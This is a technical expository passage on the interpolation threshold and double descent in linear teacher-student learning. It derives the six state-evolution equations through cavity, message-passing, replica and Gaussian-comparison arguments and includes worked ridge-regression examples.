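# State-evolution equations for high-dimensional learning and the interpolation threshold

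## What is the interpolation threshold?

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. A model with less freedom leaves some training error, and one with more can fit the data in many different ways. Error on new data is often highest at the threshold. For a large class of models, theorists can compute this error at the threshold and on either side of it without training a model, by solving a few coupled equations for a small number of scalar quantities. These equations describe the fixed point of a recursion called state evolution, and statistical physicists derive the same equations using the replica method.

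### Teacher and student

In *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, Cui (2024) describes machine learning as choosing a family of functions with adjustable weights, then finding the weights that minimise a total loss plus a penalty on large weights. The loss measures the misfit on each training example. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. In real applications nobody knows the rule that produced the labels, so nobody can calculate on paper how close the fitted function comes to it. Theorists therefore invent the rule, using a teacher-student model in which a "teacher" with known weights produces the labels and a "student" learns from them.

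Each of the n samples consists of an input x, a vector of d numbers, and a label y. Let the d numbers be independent standard Gaussians, so that no direction in the input space is special (such data are "isotropic"). The teacher has a fixed weight vector w* and produces

y = w*·x/√d + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise of variance σ². The factor 1/√d keeps the output of ordinary size however large d becomes. The student predicts w·x/√d with its own weights w, which minimise

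½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ/√d)² + (λ/2)|w|².

This is ridge regression with ridge strength λ. As λ goes to zero from above (the "ridgeless limit"), the method becomes ordinary least squares. When many weight vectors fit the data equally well, the solution approaches the shortest one.

The training error is the average squared misfit on the n samples. The test error, which is what matters to a user, is the expected squared misfit on a fresh sample from the same source. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, place the interpolation threshold at the size where a growing model first reaches zero training error, in the ridgeless limit of an infinitely large problem. For the linear student, fitting every label means solving n equations in d unknowns. A solution exists for practically any inputs and any labels when n ≤ d, but the noise makes the equations inconsistent when n > d. The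 threshold is therefore at α = 1, where α = n/d is the sample ratio.

### Two points, then three

An example with d = 2 shows why a model that can only just fit its training data may be unstable. We drop the factor 1/√d and take the teacher to be w* = (1, 1). The first sample has input (1, 0), so its true output is 1, and noise of +0.1 makes its label 1.1. One equation does not determine two weights, so the ridgeless student takes the solution with the smallest norm, (1.1, 0).

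The second input is (1, 0.1), which points almost the same way as the first. Its true output is 1.1, and noise of −0.1 makes the label 1.0. Now exactly one weight vector fits both labels. The first sample gives w₁ = 1.1, and the second gives 1.1 + 0.1·w₂ = 1.0, so w₂ = −1, which has the wrong sign. The student fits both labels perfectly, but its squared distance from the teacher has risen from 1.01 after one sample to 4.01 after two. The error grows because w₂ has to account for a 0.2 difference in noise between two inputs that differ by only 0.1.

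Adding a third sample with input (0, 1) and label 1.1 reduces the squared distance to 0.008. No weight vector fits all three labels, and the least-squares solution is about (0.996, 1.090). The third input helps this much because it lies exactly in the direction that the first two samples barely cover. Another near-copy of the first input would have helped far less.

Without the noise, the first two samples alone would have returned (1, 1) exactly. More generally, *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts) identifies three conditions that must all hold for the test error to spike: the training inputs vary very little in some direction, the test input has a sizeable component along that direction, and even the best model of the given kind makes errors on the training labels. These errors can come from noise, from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, or from missing features.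 In experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one, the spike shrank or vanished when any one of the conditions was absent.

It is rare for two random inputs in the plane to be nearly parallel, but in high dimension d, a new input almost always lies close to the span of the earlier ones once their number n is near d. Nakkiran (2019) explains why in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. A new input has squared length of about d, but the part of it outside the span of the n earlier inputs has squared length of only about d − n. With d = 1000, almost all of the second input lies outside the span of the first. For the thousandth input, only about a thousandth of the squared length lies outside the span of the earlier ones, and the student has to determine its last free direction from that small component.

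### Double descent

Textbooks plot test error against model size, for a fixed number of samples, as a U-shaped curve. Small models miss structure in the data (bias), and larger ones fit chance patterns in the sample (variance). In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the plot past the threshold. They passed 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST through N random, fixed features, so that training adjusted only the N output weights. The test error followed the U, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. It then fell below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called double descent. Their explanation is that many exact fits exist beyond the threshold, and that having more features allows exact fits that are smoother and have shorter coefficient vectors. In a toy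 example with ten data points, the scaled length of the coefficient vector was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

The effect can occur without neural networks or label noise. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, fits polynomials to 51 evenly spaced samples of the function tanh(10x). At degree 50 the polynomial has exactly 51 coefficients, and its largest error exceeds 10⁷. The error then drops steeply up to about degree 58, though it never goes to zero. The function is not a polynomial, and the resulting misfit acts like label noise.

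The second version of the curve shows test error as data is added to a fixed model. Nakkiran simulated the linear setting above with d = 1000, a teacher of length one and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The test error first falls as n grows, but as n nears 1000, extra samples make the student worse. The error peaks at about n = 1000 and only declines after that.

Large networks can also do worse with more training data. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate German into English from 4,000 and from 18,000 samples. For some model sizes, the larger set gave the worse test loss. Fitting 18,000 samples takes a bigger model, so the peak in test loss moved to larger model sizes, including some that had been past the peak with 4,000 samples. Because parameter counts are a poor guide to how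 much data such networks can fit, they measured a training procedure by the largest number of samples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They found the peak where this number roughly equals n. The peak was clearest when they had corrupted some of the labels, and with clean labels it was often only a plateau.

In the plain linear setting, each new weight comes with a new input coordinate, so changing the model size d also changes the teacher. Changing the sample count n moves the same ratio without changing the teacher, so sweeping n is the cleaner experiment. Varying the model alone requires random features, as in the MNIST example. There can also be more than one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) reports one peak for isotropic data and additional ones when the training set contains shuffled copies of its own samples.

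According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because early stopping and similar practices remove it. It still matters for theory because any theory that correctly describes learning near the threshold has captured how noise affects the fit.

The peak in test error was observed long before it was named. Belkin and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) soon corrected the historical record in the same journal. Vallet and co-workers had found the peak experimentally in 1989, in classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. In 1990, Opper and co-workers published the first theory, which placed the peak at α = 1 and proved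 that, in particular settings with d going to infinity, the error improves as soon as one moves away from it. Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000. Belkin and colleagues had suggested that the peak was neglected because classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features and almost always regularised richer families, which flattens the peak. Trefethen dates the rising half of the polynomial curve to 1901 and the falling half to the least-squares algorithms of the 1970s, and wonders whether anyone connected the two before 2019, though for regression they had already been connected in the work of 1989 and 1990.

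### Why large problems are predictable

One small dataset, like the pair of points above, may be lucky or unlucky. Large ones are much alike, and this makes a theory possible. The relevant regime is the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while α stays fixed. (Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow. Least squares then simply finds the teacher, and no peak is left to explain.)

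Take a fresh input x that played no part in training. The teacher's noiseless output is ν = w*·x/√d, and the student's output is μ = w·x/√d. Both are weighted sums of the same Gaussian coordinates, so together they form a Gaussian pair with mean zero, and three numbers specify the pair completely:

ρ = |w*|²/d, m = w*·w/d, q = |w|²/d.

The first is the teacher's squared length, which does not depend on training. The overlap m measures how closely the student aligns with the teacher, and q is the student's squared length. Physicists call m and q order parameters.

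The test error follows in two lines. The label is ν + ε, so the expected squared misfit is

E[(ν + ε − μ)²] = E[ν²] + E[μ²] − 2E[νμ] + E[ε²].

The terms that pair ε with ν or μ have dropped out, because the fresh noise has mean zero and is independent of both. Since the coordinates of x are independent with variance one, E[ν²] = ρ, E[μ²] = q and E[νμ] = m. Hence

test error = ρ + q − 2m + σ².

A student with all weights at zero has m = q = 0, so its error is ρ + σ². For a perfect student, m = q = ρ and only the noise term σ² remains. The first three terms also equal |w − w*|²/d, which is the squared distance in the two-point example up to a scale factor.

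Since the overlap is at most √(ρq) in absolute value, the test error in the formula lies between (√q − √ρ)² + σ² and (√q + √ρ)² + σ². With the teacher fixed, the error can become very large only if q does. This agrees with the MNIST experiment, where the length of the learned coefficients peaked at the threshold together with the test error.

Each of m and q is an average over d coordinates, and such averages vary less as d grows, so for large d the values of m and q are nearly the same from one training set to the next. If the teacher's weights are themselves standard Gaussians, ρ lies near 1 with a typical deviation of √(2/d), which is 4.5 per cent at d = 1000 and 0.14 per cent at d = 1,000,000. Trained weights are harder to analyse, because their coordinates all depend on the same data. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic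 datasets*, proved that under mild conditions, for convex losses with a ridge penalty, the training and test errors converge to fixed values determined by six coupled scalar equations. Their result also covers correlated inputs, for which the covariance matrix of the data enters the definitions of m and q. The limit can be a good approximation even at modest sizes. Rocks and Mehta found that their own infinite-size formulas agreed very closely with simulations at sizes between about 10 and 1000.

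### Curvature and the Hessian

Low curvature in the training loss makes q large. With a single weight and no ridge, the loss is L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)², a parabola whose second derivative is Σ xᵢ². Adding a term −h·w to the loss moves the minimum by h divided by the second derivative, so the same h moves it further when the curvature is lower. Label noise adds such a term, with h = Σ xᵢεᵢ.

With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose entry in row j and column k is ∂²L/∂wⱼ∂wₖ. For the square loss it equals XᵀX/d, where the rows of X are the training inputs. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves independently, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A push along an eigenvector moves the minimum by the size of the push divided by the corresponding eigenvalue.

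In the example in the plane (again without the factor 1/d), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 after one sample. The zero eigenvalue does not amplify the noise, because the shortest solution does not move along its direction. After two samples the eigenvalues are about 2.005 and 0.005. The noise contributes only 0.01 along the weak direction, but dividing by 0.005 turns this into the error of 2 in the second weight. After three samples the eigenvalues are 2.01 and 1, and the same kind of noise has little effect. A ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1 the two-sample fit becomes (1, 0), at squared distance 1 from the teacher instead of 4.01. The penalty removes the large error caused by the noise, but it holds the second weight at zero.

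Rocks and Mehta trace the diverging test error to small eigenvalues of this kind, which belong to directions that the training inputs sample poorly. A theory of the threshold should predict the test error at every α, given λ, ρ, σ² and the loss. It should also predict the location and height of the peak. Counting equations gives the location for the linear student with square loss, but not for other losses or for networks, and it doesn't give the height. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues worked out such a theory for the ridgeless case in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). For deep networks, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still find a complete theoretical account "elusive".

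## Where do the equations come from?

The overlap m and the squared length q determine the test error, but they are hard to predict because the trained weights depend on every training input. The student's prediction is Gaussian on a fresh input but not on a training input, because training has pulled that prediction towards the input's label. To avoid this problem, we can remove one sample, train on the rest, and work out what changes when the sample is added back. Physicists call this the cavity method, and statisticians call it leave-one-out.

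The argument works for any smooth convex loss. Let the student minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, zᵢ) + (λ/2)|w|², where zᵢ = w·xᵢ/√d,

and write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of ℓ(y, z) with respect to the prediction z. Ridge regression has ℓ = ½(y − z)², so ℓ′ = z − y and ℓ″ = 1.

### Leaving out one sample

Train on every sample except the i-th, and call the resulting weights w₋. Their prediction on the missing input is μ = w₋·xᵢ/√d. That input had no influence on w₋, so it is as good as a fresh test input. The teacher's output ν and the left-out prediction μ therefore form a Gaussian pair with mean zero, variances ρ and q, and covariance m. (Strictly, this m and q belong to w₋, but one sample among n changes them by a vanishing amount.)

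Now put the sample back. Near w₋, the regularised loss of the other samples rises like a bowl, by

½ (w − w₋)ᵀ H (w − w₋),

where H is the Hessian of that regularised loss. The quadratic form is accurate enough because one sample moves each weight by only about 1/√d. Suppose the returning sample shifts its own prediction from μ to z. Many weight vectors give the prediction z, and the one that raises the other samples' loss the least lies in the direction H⁻¹xᵢ from w₋. The rise in loss is then (z − μ)²/(2V), with

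V = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ/d.

Because xᵢ is independent of H, V is a sum of many small random terms, and for large d it is close to tr(H⁻¹)/d, the same value for every sample. V is the response, meaning that a small push h on one prediction moves that prediction by Vh. It is large when the other samples poorly constrain the weights along xᵢ.

The fitted prediction z balances the sample's own loss against the cost of disturbing the others. It minimises

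ℓ(y, z) + (z − μ)²/(2V).

The map from μ to this minimiser is the proximal operator of the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = μ + Vr, where r = −ℓ′(y, z) is the residual. For the square loss r is simply y − z, and

z = (μ + Vy)/(1 + V).

If the left-out prediction is 0 and the label is 1, the fitted prediction is 0.5 when V = 1 and 0.9 when V = 9. A student with a large response V nearly reproduces its training labels, whatever it would have predicted without them. The same formula gives y − z = (y − μ)/(1 + V), where y − z is a training residual and y − μ is a test residual. After squaring and averaging, the training error equals the test error divided by (1 + V)².

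Other papers derive the proximal operator in slightly different ways. *Correction of overfitting bias in regression models* (2022) expands the likelihood equations of the left-out fit around the full fit and obtains the same map. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) uses a separate response for each sample, the finite-size counterpart of V. It aims to turn the heuristic into a proof for robust regression, which uses losses that limit the influence of outliers.

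### Leaving out one weight

Given m, q and V, the first step yields the distribution of every fitted prediction. To find m, q and V themselves, apply the same idea to a single weight. At the minimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to w_k is zero, so

λw_k = Σᵢ rᵢ x_ik/√d,

where x_ik is the k-th coordinate of input i. Take coordinate k away from both the teacher and the student and train again. The residuals of this smaller problem do not depend on the numbers x_ik. When the coordinate returns, the teacher's output on sample i gains w*_k x_ik/√d and the student's prediction gains w_k x_ik/√d. Each residual changes slightly, and the sum on the right splits into three parts.

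The old residuals multiply independent Gaussian numbers, so they contribute Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance (1/d)Σᵢ rᵢ², which tends to q̂ = αE[r²]. The change in the teacher's output contributes terms containing x_ik², which averages to one, so these terms add up to m̂w*_k with m̂ = αE[∂r/∂ν]. The change in the student's prediction likewise contributes −V̂w_k, with V̂ = −αE[∂r/∂μ]. The quadratic penalty (z − μ)²/(2V) accounts for the readjustment of all the other weights, so ∂r/∂μ already includes it. A shift in one sample's prediction also changes the residuals of other samples, but those terms multiply independent inputs and average out.

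Collecting the parts gives

w_k = (m̂w*_k + √q̂ ξ_k)/(λ + V̂),

where ξ_k is a standard Gaussian independent of w*_k. Each trained weight is thus a rescaled copy of the teacher's weight with noise on top. *The cavity method for analysis of large-scale penalized regression* (2015) closes its equations similarly, by removing one variable and then one constraint.

Adding h to the numerator changes w_k by h/(λ + V̂). The average response per unit of h across the weights is tr(H⁻¹)/d, so V = 1/(λ + V̂). The data add V̂ to the denominator just as the ridge penalty adds λ, so V̂ can be called the effective curvature.

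### The six equations

Multiplying the formula for w_k by w*_k and averaging over the weights gives m, and squaring it gives q. For isotropic inputs and a ridge penalty the complete system is:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V = 1/(λ + V̂) | Response to a push: one over the total curvature |
| m = ρm̂/(λ + V̂) | Overlap with the teacher: signal over total curvature |
| q = (ρm̂² + q̂)/(λ + V̂)² | Squared length: signal and noise together |
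| V̂ = αE[ℓ″/(1 + Vℓ″)] | Curvature that the data supply to a weight |
| m̂ = αE[∂r/∂ν] | Strength of the signal that the residuals carry about the teacher |
| q̂ = αE[r²] | Variance of the noise that the residuals feed into each weight |

The expectations are over the Gaussian pair (ν, μ) and the label noise. Since m and q set the covariance of that pair, the lower three equations depend on the upper three, which in turn depend on the lower three. The loss appears only in the lower three, and the penalty only in the upper three.

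The curvature equation follows from the definition of V̂. Differentiating z = μ − Vℓ′(y, z) with respect to μ gives ∂z/∂μ = 1/(1 + Vℓ″), and since r = (z − μ)/V, −∂r/∂μ = ℓ″/(1 + Vℓ″). Here ℓ″ is evaluated at the fitted prediction z, not at the left-out prediction μ. A sample with ℓ″ = 0 contributes no curvature. A sample with very large ℓ″ contributes at most 1/V, because its prediction is already nearly fixed and more curvature barely changes it. The equivalent form V̂ = (α/V)(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]) still works where the loss has corners and ℓ″ does not exist. When the label jumps as ν crosses zero, as a ±1 label does, integration by parts turns the signal equation into m̂ = (αE[νr] + mV̂)/ρ.

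This is the system of Loureiro and colleagues. For correlated inputs, let c_k be the variance of the inputs along their k-th principal direction, and w*_k the teacher's weight along it. Then

V = (1/d) Σ_k c_k/(λ + V̂c_k),

m = (m̂/d) Σ_k c_k²w*_k²/(λ + V̂c_k),

q = (1/d) Σ_k (q̂c_k² + m̂²c_k³w*_k²)/(λ + V̂c_k)²,

and ρ = (1/d) Σ_k c_kw*_k². The other three equations keep their form. With every c_k equal to one, the sums reduce to the entries in the table.

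### Solving them by iteration

For most losses, the equations have no closed-form solution and are usually solved by repeated substitution. The solver starts from a guess for V, m and q, computes V̂, m̂ and q̂ from them, uses these in the upper three equations to update V, m and q, and repeats until the values stop changing.

The square loss makes each round a matter of arithmetic. There r = (y − μ)/(1 + V), so V̂ = m̂ = α/(1 + V) and q̂ = αT/(1 + V)², where T = ρ + q − 2m + σ² is the test error. Take α = 2, λ = 1, ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and start from a student with zero weights, for which m = q = 0 and V = 1/λ = 1. The first round gives V̂ = m̂ = 1 and q̂ = 0.625, hence V = m = 0.5 and q = 1.625/4 = 0.406. Continuing in this way:

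| Round | V | m | q | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.434 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.432 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.431 | 0.510 |
| Limit | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.430 | 0.509 |

The training error at the limit is 0.509/(1.414)², or 0.254. The calculation uses no dataset, and the compute it needs does not grow with n or d.

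For other losses the expectations become low-dimensional integrals, which are evaluated numerically. The logistic loss, the standard choice for classification, has no closed-form proximal operator, so the program also solves a one-variable equation at every integration point. Loureiro and colleagues published code that does this and proved that the fixed point is unique for convex problems. Non-convex problems may have several fixed points, and Loureiro (2024) warns in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* that the starting guess then determines which one the iteration reaches.

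Convergence can also be slow. With the square loss and λ = 0, each round replaces V by (1 + V)/α, so for α > 1 the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a factor of α per round. When α is close to 1, it hardly shrinks.

### Approximate message passing

The rounds in the table also describe an algorithm that trains the student on actual data. Approximate message passing keeps a weight vector w and one residual per sample, and it updates them in turn. Let X be the n × d matrix with the training inputs as rows. Round t computes

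μᵗ = Xwᵗ/√d − Vᵗrᵗ⁻¹,

rᵗ = (zᵗ − μᵗ)/Vᵗ, where zᵗ is the proximal operator applied to μᵗ,

wᵗ⁺¹ = (Xᵀrᵗ/√d + V̂ᵗwᵗ)/(λ + V̂ᵗ).

The two scalars follow the same pattern as before, with V̂ᵗ = −(1/d) Σᵢ ∂rᵢ/∂μᵢ and Vᵗ⁺¹ = 1/(λ + V̂ᵗ). Each round consists of two matrix multiplications and simple functions applied entry by entry, so its running time is proportional to the size of X.

Without the term −Vᵗrᵗ⁻¹, the first line would be the student's ordinary prediction on its training inputs. This extra piece is the Onsager correction, and the second round shows why the algorithm needs it. The starting weights are zero and know nothing of the data, so the first round raises no difficulty. But w¹ contains Xᵀr⁰, and so the prediction Xw¹/√d on sample i contains the sum

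Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ/d) r⁰ⱼ/(λ + V̂⁰).

The terms with j ≠ i are numerous, small and of random sign, so their sum behaves like a Gaussian variable correlated with the teacher's output. The term with j = i is approximately r⁰ᵢ/(λ + V̂⁰) = V¹r⁰ᵢ, because |xᵢ|²/d is close to one. This is the sample's own earlier residual multiplied by V¹, and the correction subtracts it. The remaining sum has the same distribution as a prediction on a left-out sample, although the algorithm leaves none out. In later rounds the dependence on X is more complicated, but the same single correction term still cancels it.

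The pair (ν, μᵗ) is therefore Gaussian in every round, and is specified by three numbers, ρ, mᵗ and qᵗ. The six equations, with the hatted variables at time t and the rest at time t + 1, carry these numbers from one round to the next. This recursion is called state evolution. Each row of the table above therefore predicts the test error of the algorithm's weights after the number of rounds it lists, on a large dataset with the same α, λ, ρ and σ². Loureiro points out that this is unusual, since even gradient descent has no such simple description.

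At a fixed point of the algorithm, nothing changes from one round to the next. The first line then gives Xw/√d = μ + Vr, which is the fitted prediction z, so r = −ℓ′(y, Xw/√d). In the last line the V̂w terms cancel, leaving λw = Xᵀr/√d. Substituting this r shows that the gradient of the regularised loss is zero at w. For a convex loss and λ > 0, the minimiser is the only such point. Cui gives the corresponding result for networks with a few hidden units, where a fixed point of message passing is a fixed point of gradient descent.

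Leaving out the correction would change the final estimate as well as the intermediate ones. With the square loss, a fixed point of the uncorrected iteration satisfies λ(1 + V)w = Xᵀ(y − Xw/√d)/√d, which is the equation for ridge regression with strength λ(1 + V). In the worked example, the ridge strength would be 1.414 instead of 1.

Loureiro traces the idea to equations that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer wrote in 1977 for disordered magnets. Their original update schedule was unstable, and Bolthausen fixed it by using the previous round's residual in the correction. Donoho and co-workers coined the present name in 2009, and Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution for linear models in 2011. A newer proof, *A leave-one-out approach to approximate message passing* (2023), removes a single row or column of the matrix and keeps it out through all the rounds, returning to the argument at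 the start of this section. These theorems hold for a fixed number of rounds as d grows. Reaching the minimiser also requires the iteration to converge, which convexity makes manageable.

### The replica method

Statistical physicists had found such equations by a different route. They turn the minimisation into a problem about probabilities. Write L(w) for the regularised training loss and define the partition function

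Z = ∫ exp(−βL(w)) dw.

The partition function Z normalises a probability distribution over weight vectors that gives higher probability to lower loss. As the inverse temperature β grows (the "zero-temperature limit"), the distribution concentrates on the minimiser of L, and −log Z/(βd) tends to the smallest loss per weight. Adding a term to L and differentiating log Z then gives the average of any chosen quantity.

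The calculation needs the average of log Z over datasets, not the average of Z. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues illustrate the difference with coin flips in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*. Let X be the number of heads in N fair flips and Y = 2^X. A typical value of Y is about 2^(N/2), but its mean is 1.5^N, because rare runs with many heads dominate the average. For 100 flips, the mean is about 360 times the typical value. Rare cases do not dominate the average of log Y or log Z, and for large d, log Z is nearly the same for every dataset.

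Averaging a logarithm of an integral is difficult, whereas averaging a whole-number power is feasible. The replica trick uses the identity

E[log Z] = lim (1/s) log E[Z^s] as s → 0.

(Most texts call the exponent n and refer to the "n → 0" limit, but here n is the number of samples.) When s is a whole number, Z^s is an integral over s copies of the student, all trained on the same data. On any one sample, the outputs of the teacher and the s copies are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance consists of the overlaps m_a between copy a and the teacher and Q_ab between copies a and b. The average over data therefore depends on the weights only through these overlaps. The average of Z^s then becomes an integral of exp(d × a function of the overlaps) over the overlaps, and for large d the function's stationary point dominates the integral. The hatted variables enter here as the Fourier variables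 that enforce the definitions of the overlaps.

Finding the stationary point for arbitrary Q_ab is too hard, so one assumes replica symmetry: every copy has the same overlap m with the teacher, and every pair of distinct copies has the same overlap q. The squared length of a single copy exceeds q by an amount that shrinks as V/β. This V is the response from the leave-one-out argument, since in a quadratic bowl with Hessian H the random spread of the weights is H⁻¹/β. With the ansatz in place one can send s to zero. As β → ∞, the integral over a single prediction, of exp(−β[ℓ(y, z) + (z − μ)²/(2V)]), concentrates where the bracket is smallest, and so the proximal operator reappears. For isotropic data the result is a function of six variables,

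Φ = mm̂ + ½(q̂V − qV̂) + αE[M(μ, y)] − (ρm̂² + q̂)/(2(λ + V̂)),

where M(μ, y) is the smallest value over z of ℓ(y, z) + (z − μ)²/(2V). Setting its six derivatives to zero gives the six equations. The derivative with respect to q̂, for instance, is ½V − ½/(λ + V̂), which vanishes when V = 1/(λ + V̂). At the solution, Φ equals the smallest regularised training loss divided by d. In the worked example both come to 0.470.

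The calculation is short, but Loureiro identifies two steps that mathematicians object to. The first swaps the limits d → ∞ and s → 0. The second computes E[Z^s] only for whole numbers s, then treats the resulting formula as valid near s = 0. The calculation also assumes replica symmetry, though one can prove this for convex losses and for Bayes-optimal inference, in which the student knows the exact process that generated the data. Loureiro and colleagues nevertheless call the method a "seemingly never failing" heuristic, and its record in physics is strong. Montanari (2026) recounts the best-known confirmation in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*. Talagrand, building on work by Guerra, proved Parisi's formula for the free energy of a disordered magnet, which physicists' theory had predicted.

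### Proof by Gaussian comparison

Loureiro and colleagues proved the six equations without replicas, by means of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. Gordon's original inequality dates from the 1980s. The theorem compares two random optimisation problems:

P = min over w, max over u, of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u),

A = min over w, max over u, of |w| g·u + |u| h·w + ψ(w, u).

In the first problem, G is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The second replaces G with two Gaussian vectors, g and h, which makes the problem much easier to solve. For every number c, the probability that P < c is at most twice the probability that A ≤ c. If w and u range over convex sets, and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, then the probability that P > c is also at most twice the probability that A ≥ c. Together, these bounds imply that if A converges to some value as d grows, P converges to the same value.

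Ridge regression shows how this leads to the equations. Let e = w − w* be the student's error, so that the misfit on sample i is e·xᵢ/√d − εᵢ. The identity ½v² = max over u of (uv − ½u²) turns the training problem into

min over e, max over u, of uᵀXe/√d − u·ε − ½|u|² + (λ/2)|w* + e|².

This has the form of P. In the auxiliary problem, |e| g·u + |u| h·e replaces uᵀXe. The direction of u then matters only through its product with the vector |e|g/√d − ε. That vector has n independent entries of variance |e|²/d + σ², which is the test error T, so its length is close to √(nT). The best u points along it. Writing |u| = b√d and dividing everything by d leaves

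b√(αT) − ½b² + b h·e/d + (λ/2)|w* + e|²/d.

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives w = (V̂w* − bh)/(λ + V̂), with V̂ = b√(α/T). The leave-one-out argument gives the same formula for a trained weight, with b = √q̂ and −h as the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b(1 + V) = √(αT), or q̂ = αT/(1 + V)². Substituting this into the expression for V̂ gives V̂ = α/(1 + V). These are the ridge equations used to compute the table.

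For a general loss, the proof needs one more step because the labels depend on X through the teacher's output, and subtraction cannot remove that dependence. The proof splits each input into its part along the teacher and an independent remainder, then applies the comparison only to the remainder. This leads to a min-max problem in six scalars, convex in three and concave in the other three. Loureiro and colleagues show that the solution is unique and that a change of variables turns the optimality conditions into the six equations.

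The comparison concerns optimal values, while the test error is a property of the minimiser. To connect the two, we restrict both problems to the weight vectors whose test error differs noticeably from the prediction. If this clearly raises the optimal value of the auxiliary problem, it does the same for the training problem, so the true minimiser cannot be one of these vectors. The set of these vectors need not be convex because, as *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (2026) notes, this step uses only the one-sided inequality, which requires no convexity.

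Researchers had known for some time that the comparison theorem and message passing lead to the same scalar equations. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (Malik and Hassibi, 2026) also connects the vectors in the two methods. For regularised linear regression, Malik and Hassibi assume that the original and auxiliary problems have the same solution for suitable g and h. Combining the optimality conditions of the two problems then gives the fixed-point equations of message passing, including the Onsager correction. The vector h is the noise in the algorithm's estimate of the weights, and g is the noise in its residuals. The result extends to other smooth losses. The derivation also assumes that both sets of optimality conditions use the same slope of the penalty wherever it has a corner, and that g and h remain independent Gaussians once chosen to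 make the solutions match. Malik and Hassibi sketch a route that avoids assuming that the solutions and slopes match, but it still requires a proof that the noise in the weights has the predicted distribution.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorem of Loureiro and colleagues requires a convex loss, a convex penalty, jointly Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio n/d. It covers the square, logistic and hinge losses with a ridge penalty. Under further regularity conditions, the probability that the training or test error differs from its predicted value by more than a small δ is at most (C/δ²)exp(−cnδ⁴). This bound guarantees fast convergence, but because the constants C and c are unspecified, it can't be used to calculate how large n must be in practice.

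The objective must also grow without bound in every direction. A positive ridge strength ensures this, but with λ = 0 and α < 1 this condition fails, since many weight vectors fit the data equally well. The ridgeless curves for α < 1 therefore come from taking d → ∞ and then λ → 0. For the square loss, random matrix theory gives an independent check, because the ridge solution has an explicit formula and its errors reduce to traces of random matrices.

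For non-convex losses, the one-sided inequality still gives a lower bound on the smallest training loss, but the theorem no longer gives the matching upper bound. The replica method does not require convexity, and for many non-convex models it is the only source of the equations, although replica symmetry can fail there. The theorem also does not cover non-Gaussian inputs, but *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) extends the comparison argument to some of them.

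## What error do they predict as data grow?

For ridge regression with isotropic inputs, the six equations have a closed-form solution, which gives the test error as a function of the sample ratio α. We set ρ = 1, so the teacher's noiseless output has variance one and σ² is the noise-to-signal ratio. A student with all weights at zero then has test error 1 + σ².

### A quadratic for the response

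With the square loss, the equations for the effective curvature and the response are

V̂ = α/(1 + V) and V = 1/(λ + V̂).

Neither m, q nor the noise appears in them, so they can be solved first. Substituting one into the other and multiplying out gives

λV² + (λ + α − 1)V − 1 = 0.

The two roots multiply to −1/λ, so exactly one of them is positive, and the response must be positive:

V = [1 − α − λ + √((1 − α − λ)² + 4λ)]/(2λ).

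The order parameters follow from V. The square loss has m̂ = V̂, so m = V̂V, which equals 1 − λV. The squared length is q = m² + q̂V², with q̂ = αE/(1 + V)², where E is the test error including the label noise. Since E = 1 + q − 2m + σ²,

E = σ² + λ²V² + αE·V²/(1 + V)².

E appears on both sides because errors in the weights enlarge the residuals, and larger residuals put more noise into the weights. Solving for E gives

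E = (σ² + λ²V²)/(1 − αV²/(1 + V)²).

The quadratic simplifies this to E = (1 + V)(σ² + λ²V²)/(1 + λV²). In the earlier worked example (α = 2, λ = 1, σ² = 0.25), the quadratic is V² + 2V − 1 = 0, and its positive root is V = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. This gives E ≈ 0.509, the value that the iteration approached.

Loureiro lists papers by Hertz and Krogh from 1991 and 1992 among the earliest exact derivations of this error in physics, and credits El Karoui (2013) and Dicker (2016) with rigorous treatments.

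### Without a penalty

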